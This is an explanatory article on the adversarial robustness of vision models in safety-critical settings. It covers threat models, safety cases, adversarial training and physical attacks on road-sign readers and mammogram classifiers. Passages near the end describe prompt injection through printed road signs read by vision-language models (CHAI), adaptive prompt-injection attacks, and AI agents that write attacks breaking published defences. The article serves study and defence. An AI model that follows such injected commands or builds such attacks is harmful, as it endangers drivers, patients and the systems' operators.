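# Adversarial robustness of safety-critical vision systems when the attacker is not known in advance

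## What are a threat model and a safety case?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs. Spam filters were an early target. Research on vision models, which turn images into labels or scores, grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a good classifier mislabel it. Researchers have since proposed many defences, most of which assume something about what the attacker will do. Carmakers and hospitals have to rely on such assumptions without knowing who will attack their systems, or how.

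Engineers use a threat model to record their assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They also record assumptions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### A road-sign reader and a mammogram classifier

Two systems illustrate these ideas. One is a road-sign reader, software that identifies the sign in a picture from a car's camera. Every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024 must have speed assistance that warns a speeding driver or gently slows the car, according to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. WhichCar (2022) reported that the system may take the limit from a sign-recognising camera or from a satellite-navigation database. The driver can always override the system.

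The other is a mammogram classifier, which takes an X-ray image of the breast and returns a score for the likelihood of cancer. Sweden's MASAI trial, with 105,934 women, tested one in the national screening programme. A commercial AI product scored the scans of about half the women from 1 to 10; one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 29 percent more cancers detected and 44 percent less reading work. The score determines how many radiologists read an image, which is one reason somebody might want to tamper with it.

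An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately made to cause a model to err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer this broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because it depends on the attacker's intent. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, which also requires the input to be a slightly altered copy of an image that the model handles correctly.

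The best-known adversarial example for a road-sign reader is a stop sign with stickers on it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained a sign classifier, computed a pattern of black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti, and stuck it to a real stop sign. They then filmed the sign from a moving car. The classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8 percent of the frames, and in every image from the stationary tests. The classifier was a research model with 91 percent accuracy on its ordinary test signs, and the tests did not involve a production car's vision system.

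An adversarial change to a mammogram can be invisible. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to tell malignant from benign lesions, and it was right on 76.4 percent of images. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.004, which is about one grey level out of 256 if their pixel values run from 0 to 1, cut accuracy to 23.9 percent, well below chance. A mammogram model in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) was less fragile. Even with no defence, it stayed above 50 percent accuracy until the attack was more than thirty times as large as the one used to train its defended counterpart. The researchers suspect that the high resolution of the images, 1,024 pixels on a side, made the attack harder.

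### What goes into a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US standards institute NIST uses the same headings in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can test a claim of robustness unless these assumptions are stated. Without them, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial one would, because an attacker with no limits can replace the image.

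The attacker's goal may be any error or one particular error. Eykholt and colleagues wanted a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign, which makes theirs a targeted attack; an untargeted attacker would accept any wrong classification. The distinction disappears when there are only two possible answers, as in the mammogram classifier, but the direction of the error still matters. A missed cancer delays treatment, while a false positive could be used for insurance fraud. The goal also affects how likely an attack is. Carlini and colleagues concede that real-world attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, although researchers often use this example.

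The attacker's possible actions differ even more between the two systems. Anyone who can reach a road sign can put stickers on it without touching the car's software, but the stickers have to work from many distances and angles, and in changing light. To attack the mammogram classifier, a hacker or hospital insider needs access to the stored image, and can then set pixel values exactly. Gilmer and colleagues sort the possible actions into five kinds, ranging from changes that no human could detect to any input at all.

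Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its structure and learned parameters, and can calculate which pixel changes will raise the error fastest. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. This attacker is weaker but can still succeed, because an image that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models*, tested both kinds of attack on scans from 590 patients. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random cancer case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every ranking is backwards. With full access to a model that uses a single scan, they cut its AUC from 0.670 to 0. They then gave the altered scans to a different model, which also compares the patient's previous scan and whose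 internals the attack never used, and its AUC fell from 0.704 to 0.205. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume a white-box attacker, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

### The perturbation set and the ℓp ball

To measure robustness, researchers define a perturbation set N(x), which contains every version of an input x that the threat model lets the attacker submit. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines N as a function that assigns such a set to every possible input. The set must include x itself, since the attacker may choose to do nothing.

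The usual choice for N(x) is an ℓp ball, which holds every image within a distance ε (epsilon) of the original:

N(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε }

The value of p determines how distance is measured. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With p = 0, it is conventionally the number of pixels that differ.

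Digital images usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets every value change by up to eight steps. If three neighbouring pixels have the values 120, 200 and 64, the attacker may change them to 128, 192 and 70, because no value changes by more than 8. Changing them to 120, 200 and 74 would break the limit, even though only one pixel changes, because that pixel changes by 10. According to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), 8/255 is a common limit in benchmarks of everyday photographs such as CIFAR-10, though that study mainly uses 4/255 for medical images. A change of 8/255 is hard to see. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) shows an image before and after an 8/255 attack with a negligible visible difference,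 and attacks within that limit defeated all five detectors of AI-generated images that the study tested.

The choice of p matters as much as the choice of ε. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. If those values are scaled from 0 to 1, shifting every one by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, and turning a single black pixel white moves it 1.73. An ℓ2 limit of 1.74 therefore allows both changes, while an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows only the first.

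Real attacks often fall outside the ball. A white sticker on a red stop sign changes some colour values by a hundred steps or more, which puts the altered sign far outside the 8/255 ball around the clean one. Attacks that alter tissue in medical images are another example. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator to insert cancerous-looking tissue into healthy mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. The altered versions fooled a diagnosis model on 251 of the 363 images it had first classified correctly, including 42 of 44 cancers. Using an ℓp ball means assuming that a small change to the image leaves the right answer the same. These attacks change the diagnostic content of the image, while the patient's condition stays the same.

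### Adversarial risk and adversarial training

Once N(x) is fixed, robustness becomes a number. Dai and colleagues define the adversarial risk of a model f as

L(f) = E [ max over x′ in N(x) of loss( f(x′), y ) ]

where y is the correct answer and the loss measures how wrong the model's output is. The formula works from the inside out. For one image, find the altered version in N(x) on which the model does worst, and note the loss. Do this for every image, then take the average, which is what the E stands for. The result is a worst case over the attacker's choices and an average over the images, so a low adversarial risk still allows some individual patients to have scans that an attacker can flip.

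If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, adversarial risk is the share of images with at least one misclassified version in N(x). Suppose a classifier gets 76 of 100 mammograms right, but some permitted alteration would change its answer on 40 of those 76. Its adversarial risk is 0.64, and its true robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every permitted alteration, is 0.36.

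Evaluators cannot test every permitted version of a picture. Under the 8/255 limit, most values in a CIFAR-10 picture have 17 permitted settings, which allows about 10 to the power 3,780 versions. Evaluators therefore search for versions that the model gets wrong, and a weak search makes the model look more robust than it is. If the search found only 25 of the 40 vulnerable mammograms, they would report 51 percent instead of 36. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than originally reported.

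Adversarial training is the most common defence, and it applies the same formula during training. At each step, the training program searches N(x) for altered images that raise the current model's loss, then adjusts the model to do better on them. The attacker that the developers assume during training is the source threat model, and the attacker that the system faces in use is the target threat model. When the two match, the method helps against the attack but lowers performance on unaltered images. Zhou, Hao and colleagues retrained their two-scan mammogram model this way and raised its AUC under the transferred attack from 0.205 to 0.548, which is still barely better than chance. Its AUC on unaltered scans fell from 0.704 to 0.685. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, likewise finds that adversarial training rarely restores a model's original performance.

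### What goes into a safety case

Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms wrote safety cases long before anyone considered one for a neural network. A safety case starts with claims, such as "screening with this classifier misses no more cancers than screening without it". It supports them with evidence, such as trial results, test scores and incident records, and explains why that evidence is enough. It also states the assumptions under which the argument holds. For example, a hospital might cite the MASAI trial as evidence and assume that its own scanners and patients resemble those in Sweden and that images reach the classifier unaltered.

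A defeater is a specific reason why a step in a safety case may be wrong. Suppose a hospital argues that a missed cancer does little harm because a radiologist also reads every scan. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) provides a defeater by describing a study of 60 mammograms in which the AI had wrongly cleared some of the cancers. On those cases, radiologists working without AI had 32 percent higher sensitivity (the share of cancers found) than radiologists who saw its suggestion. The human check was therefore weaker with AI in the cases the hospital's argument depends on. The hospital would have to answer with new evidence, a change in how radiologists use the tool, or a narrower claim.

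### Safety, security and the reach of a robustness score

That example involves no attacker. Safety, in the narrow sense, concerns harm from faults and circumstances, while security concerns harm from an intelligent opponent. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes failures that arise from incomplete data or a biased model from failures that somebody causes by manipulating the system's input. The same event can be a matter of safety or security. Gilmer and colleagues point out that either the wind or an attacker can knock down a stop sign, and that a self-driving car has to cope with the missing sign in both cases.

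Failure rates from normal use cannot replace evidence about attacks. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails at random once in a billion times. A million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the fault. This may be tolerable for ordinary safety, because the circumstances that trigger the fault will be just as rare on the road. But an attacker who finds the triggering input can present it every day, so developers turn to robust accuracy.

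That evidence applies only to the N(x) used in the measurement. *Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey, states that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models. Dai and colleagues make the point mathematically. If the real attacker's set lies inside the tested one, the risk can only be equal or lower, so a sign reader's score at 8/255 also covers an attacker limited to 4/255. If the real set is strictly larger, the risk is at least as high as the measured one, but the score alone does not show how much higher.

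Under the rules that Carlini and colleagues set for fair evaluation, stickers would not count as breaking a defence that promised robustness only within 8/255, since its designers never claimed to stop them. That rule is sensible for comparing defences, but a safety case must address the safety of a driver whose car misreads a stop sign, whatever the defence promised. A safety case that relies on the score assumes that attackers will stay inside the tested N(x), even if nobody has written that assumption down.

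## Why can the attacker not be specified in advance?

That assumption would be harmless if developers could predict what attackers will submit. Under the usual rules of robustness research, which well over fifty papers used, the attacker receives a random image and may change it within an ℓp ball. Gilmer and colleagues checked whether these rules describe any real attacker. They sorted attackers by what each can submit and looked for a real product or service to illustrate each kind.

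| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that no human could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a human | A banned visitor wears a disguise that fools a face-recognition camera and the guards |
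| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spammer writes an email that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The ℓp ball comes closest to describing indistinguishable perturbations, the only kind of attack for which "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing real-world case. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, because a subtle change is easier to deny and takes longer to discover. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change can usually try a visible one. Even when a radiologist inspects a mammogram, the change need not be invisible if the radiologist sees only the altered scan. With no original for comparison, the scan only has to look like a real mammogram.

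The stop sign example doesn't fit the rules either. Computing a sticker pattern takes effort and expertise, and the pattern may not work on a production car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

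### Five things a defender may not know

A defender may be wrong about the size of the change, its type, the channel it arrives through, the attacker's goal, or whether the attacker adapts.

A developer may expect a few small stickers on a road sign, but an attacker may cover half of it with a poster. An attacker may also make changes of 8/255 to a mammogram when the classifier was trained against changes of 4/255. Robustness can disappear quickly when changes are larger than those used in training. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that a classifier of handwritten digits trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 has very little robustness to changes of 0.4.

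Guessing the size of the attacker's change correctly does not help if the defender guesses the wrong type. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large change in any ℓp distance. Gilmer and colleagues took a digit classifier that nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit and changed only the background of each image, leaving the digit readable. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across each image at a random angle, which typically caused an error within six tries without access to the model's internals. The unexpected type might be a beam of light instead of a sticker on a road, or realistic artificial tissue instead of faint noise in a hospital.

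The attacker may also make the change through a channel that nobody tested. European speed assistance can take the limit from a navigation database, so an attacker could alter the database instead of the sign. If a mammogram model compares a current scan with a previous one, an attacker could tamper with either. Wang and colleagues surveyed attacks on world models, which predict the results of actions a car or robot might take. They cite attacks at all six stages of these systems, from the incoming data to the feedback that updates the model.

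*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) divides attackers' goals into attacks on integrity, availability and privacy. Hiding one stop sign is an attack on integrity, while causing so many false speed warnings that drivers switch the system off is an attack on availability. A hospital could face all three. An attacker might lower the score of one cancer, raise the scores of thousands of healthy scans so that radiologists have to read them twice, or work out whose scans the developers used for training. Robust accuracy does not measure vulnerability to that last attack.

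Finally, only some attackers adapt to how the system responds. One person may copy a published sticker pattern without testing it. Another may buy the same model of car and try patterns on it until one succeeds. In a hospital, malicious software might make the same change to every scan, while an insider who can see the classifier's scores could adjust the change until the score drops.

### Why the attacker benefits from moving second

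Suppose a carmaker can choose between two sign readers. Reader A misreads 10 percent of signs under a sticker attack and 60 percent under a light attack, and reader B has the opposite weaknesses. If attackers have already committed themselves to stickers, the carmaker installs reader A and the error rate is 10 percent. If the carmaker has to choose first, attackers can find out which reader it installed and use the other attack, so the error rate is 60 percent. More generally, if L(f, a) is the loss of model f under attack a, then

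min over f of [ max over a of L(f, a) ] ≥ max over a of [ min over f of L(f, a) ]

The left side is the loss when the defender chooses first, and the right side is the loss when the attacker chooses first. Whoever chooses second does at least as well as they would by choosing first.

Gilmer and colleagues explain that when an attack method ignores the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect examples and train on them. If the method depends on the defender's model, the attacks change whenever the model changes, so no fixed collection of examples represents them.

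*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014) distinguishes reactive from proactive defence. A reactive designer waits for an attack, studies it, then retrains the classifier or adds features that detect it. A proactive designer simulates likely attacks and prepares for them before releasing the system.

Spam filtering has mostly been reactive. Spammers misspelled telltale words to evade text filters, and in 2005 began putting their messages inside images. Filter designers responded with software that reads text in images, so spammers added visual noise to obscure it. Designers then trained classifiers on the visual features of spam images. Biggio and Roli report that image spam later declined, but that spammers kept inventing other tricks.

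According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), reactive defence, in which a learner keeps updating itself, can compete with proactive security in certain abstract models. But the learner improves by incurring losses. An email provider can let some spam through while its filter is updated, whereas a misread stop sign or a missed cancer may cause harm that a later update cannot undo.

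Carmakers and hospitals therefore need proactive defence, which means trying to anticipate attacks. Biggio and colleagues accept that designers cannot predict how many attacks, or what kinds, a classifier will face. They claim only that preparation delays attackers, who then need more time, skill and money to find a weakness.

Experiments can measure how much an attacker gains by adapting to a defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences that clean images of web-shop pages before an AI agent reads them. With JPEG compression, the agent's accuracy was 40.0 percent when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3 percent when the attacker designed the attack around it. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6 to 12.1 percent. With a more elaborate cleaning method, it fell from 45 to 30 percent, but that test used only 20 pages and the margins of error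 overlap.

Developers of language models had a similar experience with prompt injection, in which an attacker places text or images in a model's input that the model treats as instructions or fact. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), existing attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. That autumn, researchers published adaptive attacks that got past the defences.

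### Assuming the strongest possible attacker

Even a cautious developer has to assume some limit on what the attacker can do, because no useful classifier is robust to an attacker who can do anything. With no limit, the set N(x) in the definition of adversarial risk contains every possible image, so it is the same for a patient with cancer as for a healthy one. To be robust on the patient with cancer, the classifier would have to answer "cancer" to every image, and it would then be wrong about every healthy patient. On a test set with equal numbers of each, no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 50 percent, and it could reach 50 percent only by giving every image the same answer.

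The developer could more sensibly require the classifier to give the true label of any image it receives. An attacker can defeat this requirement without altering any images, by submitting ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it because each made some mistakes on ordinary images, and many increased the number of mistakes. On one artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors even in a model that failed less than once in 100 million random tests.

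A compromise would be to keep the ℓp ball but make it large enough to cover most plausible attacks. Tramèr and colleagues show what goes wrong. For each image x, they define the smallest change that gives it a different true label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : x + Δ belongs to a different class from x }

If developers train with a limit below ε*(x), the model may still fail on larger changes that leave the label intact. A limit above ε*(x) teaches the model to keep its old answer even when the change has made that answer wrong.

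Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They used a model with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87 percent accuracy under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. Staying within that limit, they altered 100 images with an automated method and 50 by hand to try to make each look like a different digit, then asked 40 people to label the results. On the automated set, the model's labels matched the original labels for 96 percent of images but matched people's labels for only 63 percent. On the handmade set, they matched people's labels for 12 percent, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it used the original label as the right answer even when people saw a different digit.

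They chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved strong ℓp robustness, so the size of the effect may not carry over to photographs or scans. They do show that the underlying problem exists in photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change no larger than random noise that a viewer would not notice. They expect the same difficulty wherever the important object is small, because covering it takes only a small change. A small lesion on a mammogram is one example.

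A perfect measure of distance for drawing N(x) would put every image with the same true label as x closer to x than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. A developer who had one could classify every new scan correctly by comparing it with one scan known to show cancer and one known to be healthy, then giving it the label of the closer one.

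Preparing for a strong attacker also has a cost when no attacker appears. If attackers are present in a share p of cases, a model's expected accuracy is

(1 − p) × accuracy on ordinary images + p × accuracy under attack

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a model trained to resist attacks outperformed an undefended one only if attackers used the assumed method and were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. Developers of systems that read road signs or mammograms have to assume how often attackers will be present, as well as which method they will use.

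### What real attackers do

There is reason to think p is small, at least for the attacks researchers study most. Many of those attacks use gradients, which a white-box attacker calculates to choose pixel changes. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

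Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the company's detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a sample of the rest used tricks that had been known for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues offer an economic explanation, that attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who knocks over a stop sign.

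*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, while others would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection.

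Most of this evidence comes from phishing, spam and computer networks, where defenders see many attacks. An altered mammogram, by contrast, might pass for an ordinary diagnostic error and never reach an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues say only "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

Developers can simulate an attacker who follows gradients inside an ℓp ball. They have no comparable formula for people who guess, draw on experience, or submit something unlike the training data, so if real attackers work this way, developers know less about them. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Its users, who presumably had no expertise in machine learning, fooled it with objects such as a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

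Attackers without access to gradients can also find the same inputs as attackers who have it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes, keeps whichever works best, and repeats the process. This search is less efficient, but it isn't limited to a smaller set of inputs.

### Attacks written by AI agents

The economic argument depends on sophisticated attacks staying expensive, but AI agents (language models that write and run code over many steps) are making them cheaper. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code for 51 published defences of image classifiers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it altered 1,000 images within a fixed ℓ∞ limit so that the defended model's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

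In March 2025 the agent that did best on the 51 published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of them, or 21 percent. It often failed before the attack itself began, getting only 31 defences running in a usable form and calculating gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. By July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had raised the figure to 30 percent with Claude Opus 4 and 37 percent with several agents combined. The combined agents broke 87 percent of the simplified defences.

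Those figures are now old. The March paper compared its 21 percent with the 17 percent that the best agents then achieved on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 percent of Cybench's hard variant, at $1.16 per solved challenge. The comparison gives only a rough idea of how much agents have improved, because Cybench does not test adversarial examples and its puzzles are tidier than research code. Safeguards stopped some models from helping, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 90.6 percent of attempts. But DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4 percent of the challenges on a budget of $2.10.

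Agents can also attack clinical models from written instructions. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested agents by having them program a four-part security audit without starter code. One part altered patients' data to change a model's predictions, and another tried to identify whose records were in its training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively. The study was small, the clinical models used tables of patient data instead of images, and the instructions specified every attack.

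*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that devised algorithms for attacking language models, which outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Agents can also adapt during an attack. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark with 21 scenarios, AI attackers succeeded against other language models at most 1 percent of the time on their first attempt, but 8.3 to 19.0 percent of the time when they could read the replies and change tactics over 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a developer who tests against only one may miss more than half of the attacks that several would find.

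None of these 2026 experiments targeted a car's camera or a hospital's imaging AI. Besides writing the attack, an attacker has to reach the road sign or the stored scan, although the Cybench results suggest that agents could help break into a hospital's systems.

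## What have attackers been able to do to vehicle perception?

Road signs are easy to reach, and most researchers who attack sign readers have altered signs or printed false ones. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at Harman International, a supplier of car electronics, gave an early demonstration on a production car in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They could see only which speed limit the car displayed, so they trained their own classifier on German speed-limit signs, altered sign images until it misread them, and printed the results. They made the changes only in shades of grey so that the alterations could pass for wear or sun damage. Before the test, they guessed that fewer than 5 percent of the signs would also fool the car. They report that the signs consistently fooled its sign reader in drive-by tests, though results from one car are weak evidence about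 others.

### Stickers tested on four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the computer security conference NDSS in February 2025, describes a much broader test. The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular US brands and tested hiding attacks on them, in which stickers stop a sign reader from detecting a sign at all. The attacker has to print the stickers and reach the sign, but needs no access to the car.

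The researchers recreated three published attacks, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each sticker pattern on two publicly available detectors. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which made five pairs of car and sign. Six patterns for each pair gave 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in sunshine.

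The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign on all three runs, and the other 28 never did. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, and no pattern stopped that car from reading speed-limit signs. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent that the original papers had reported for attacks transferred between research models.

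An attack's success on research models poorly predicted its success on cars. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8 percent, fooled none of these four cars, although it had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper. The method of Eykholt and colleagues, with a published transfer rate of only 18.9 percent, produced one of the two successes.

With only three runs per combination, a sticker that works half the time would succeed in all three in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they count every car sold by five brands, including one they did not test, as if all of a brand's models used the same system.

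### How stored signs change the success rate

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues found that some cars store the signs they detect. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. In every trial, three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there. These cars kept the sign's type and location until they had passed the spot, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for less than about three seconds. The researchers call this design spatial memorisation.

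A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that does not exist, has to work only once. Wang and colleagues turn this into a formula by dividing the approach to the sign into m windows, each just long enough for the car to store a sign:

m = d / (v × t)

Here d is the distance at which the detector normally picks up the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest sighting that the car will store. If the attack's success rates in the windows are f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₘ, then

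hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Suppose a sign is in view for five seconds and the car needs to detect it for one second to store it. Suppose also that an attack has an independent 50 percent chance of working in each one-second window. It would hide a real sign on only 3 percent of approaches, because it would have to work in all five windows. It would make a false sign appear on 97 percent, because it would have to work in only one. The usual success rate, averaged over video frames, would be 50 percent for both.

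The correction greatly lowers the success rates of the published attacks, even when the attacker has full access to the detector. The rate for Eykholt and colleagues' method falls from 56.8 to 6.6 percent. The rate for a second attack falls from 47.5 to 5.2 percent. That attack hid the sign in 88.9 percent of frames within five metres but in only 3.1 percent between 15 and 20 metres, where a car would have time to detect the sign and store it. The rate for the third attack, which was more consistent over distance, falls from 87.1 to 45.1 percent.

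The formulas treat the windows as independent. A sticker that fools a detector in one second will probably fool it in the next, so hiding attacks may succeed more often than the formulas predict. Spatial memorisation also cannot explain why all the failed attacks on real cars failed. The one car without it resisted all six stop-sign patterns, while the car that the stickers fooled had it.

### False signs and written instructions

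Attackers can make a vehicle detect a road sign that isn't there without touching a real sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or logos but that sign recognition systems mistake for road signs. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle.

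Two production cars from leading brands drove past the attack pictures ten times in each arrangement, and any stored signs were cleared between runs. One car displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit and the other a false "Children Crossing" sign. The overall success rate was 97 percent, compared with 6.67 percent for hiding attacks. Spatial memorisation would predict this difference, but the two studies also used different methods to make their attacks.

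In a survey of 121 people, only 21 percent thought they saw a real sign in the pictures. Many might still find them odd, since fewer than half (41 percent) thought the image was likely to appear in daily life.

On the production cars, Ma and colleagues recorded only what appeared on the dashboard or central screen. They measured braking in a simulator, where the car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs. Earlier attacks designed to make a false sign appear never made the car stop. The detector recognised one of them only within about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decisions. In a European car, a false speed limit could also mislead the speed assistance.

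Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, give attackers a simpler method. Some experimental driving systems use these models to interpret the road, and the models can read text in the scene. An attacker can therefore place a printed sign with a command where the camera will see it, which is a form of prompt injection. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University demonstrated such an attack, called CHAI. They adjusted the wording and appearance of signs until models followed the commands, in tests with driving images, drones and a small robotic car. They did not test a production car.

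### Stripes, pulsed light, heat and tape

Other attacks exploit the way a sensor measures distance or forms an image. An ℓp limit on changes to the final image doesn't describe these attacks well.

A stereo camera estimates distance with two lenses side by side. Its software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far the point has shifted between them:

distance = focal length × gap between lenses / shift

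Suppose a stereo camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart. A vehicle 20 m ahead then shifts by 4.2 pixels between the two images. If its rear carries a repeating pattern, the software may match one stripe with a neighbouring stripe. An error of two pixels would change the estimated distance to 13.5 m or 38 m.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) used simple repeating patterns to make the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, register obstacles as up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than they were. Deep-learning models that estimate depth had a similar weakness. In a real driving setting, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. In simulation, the attack could work at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

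An attacker can cause a perception error without knowing machine learning or having access to the car. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and that a small pattern can be enough to cause the error. Fence stripes and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker, so carmakers have a reason to fix it even if they expect no attacks.

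Cameras with high dynamic range (HDR) have a different weakness. Many of them merge several exposures taken in quick succession to keep both bright and dark areas visible, which works only if the lighting stays steady between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, aimed a pulsing light at such cameras so that some exposures received more light than others. This could make the merged picture darker, even though the attacker had added light. The attacker needs a lamp and a clear line of sight, but no access to the camera or knowledge of its software.

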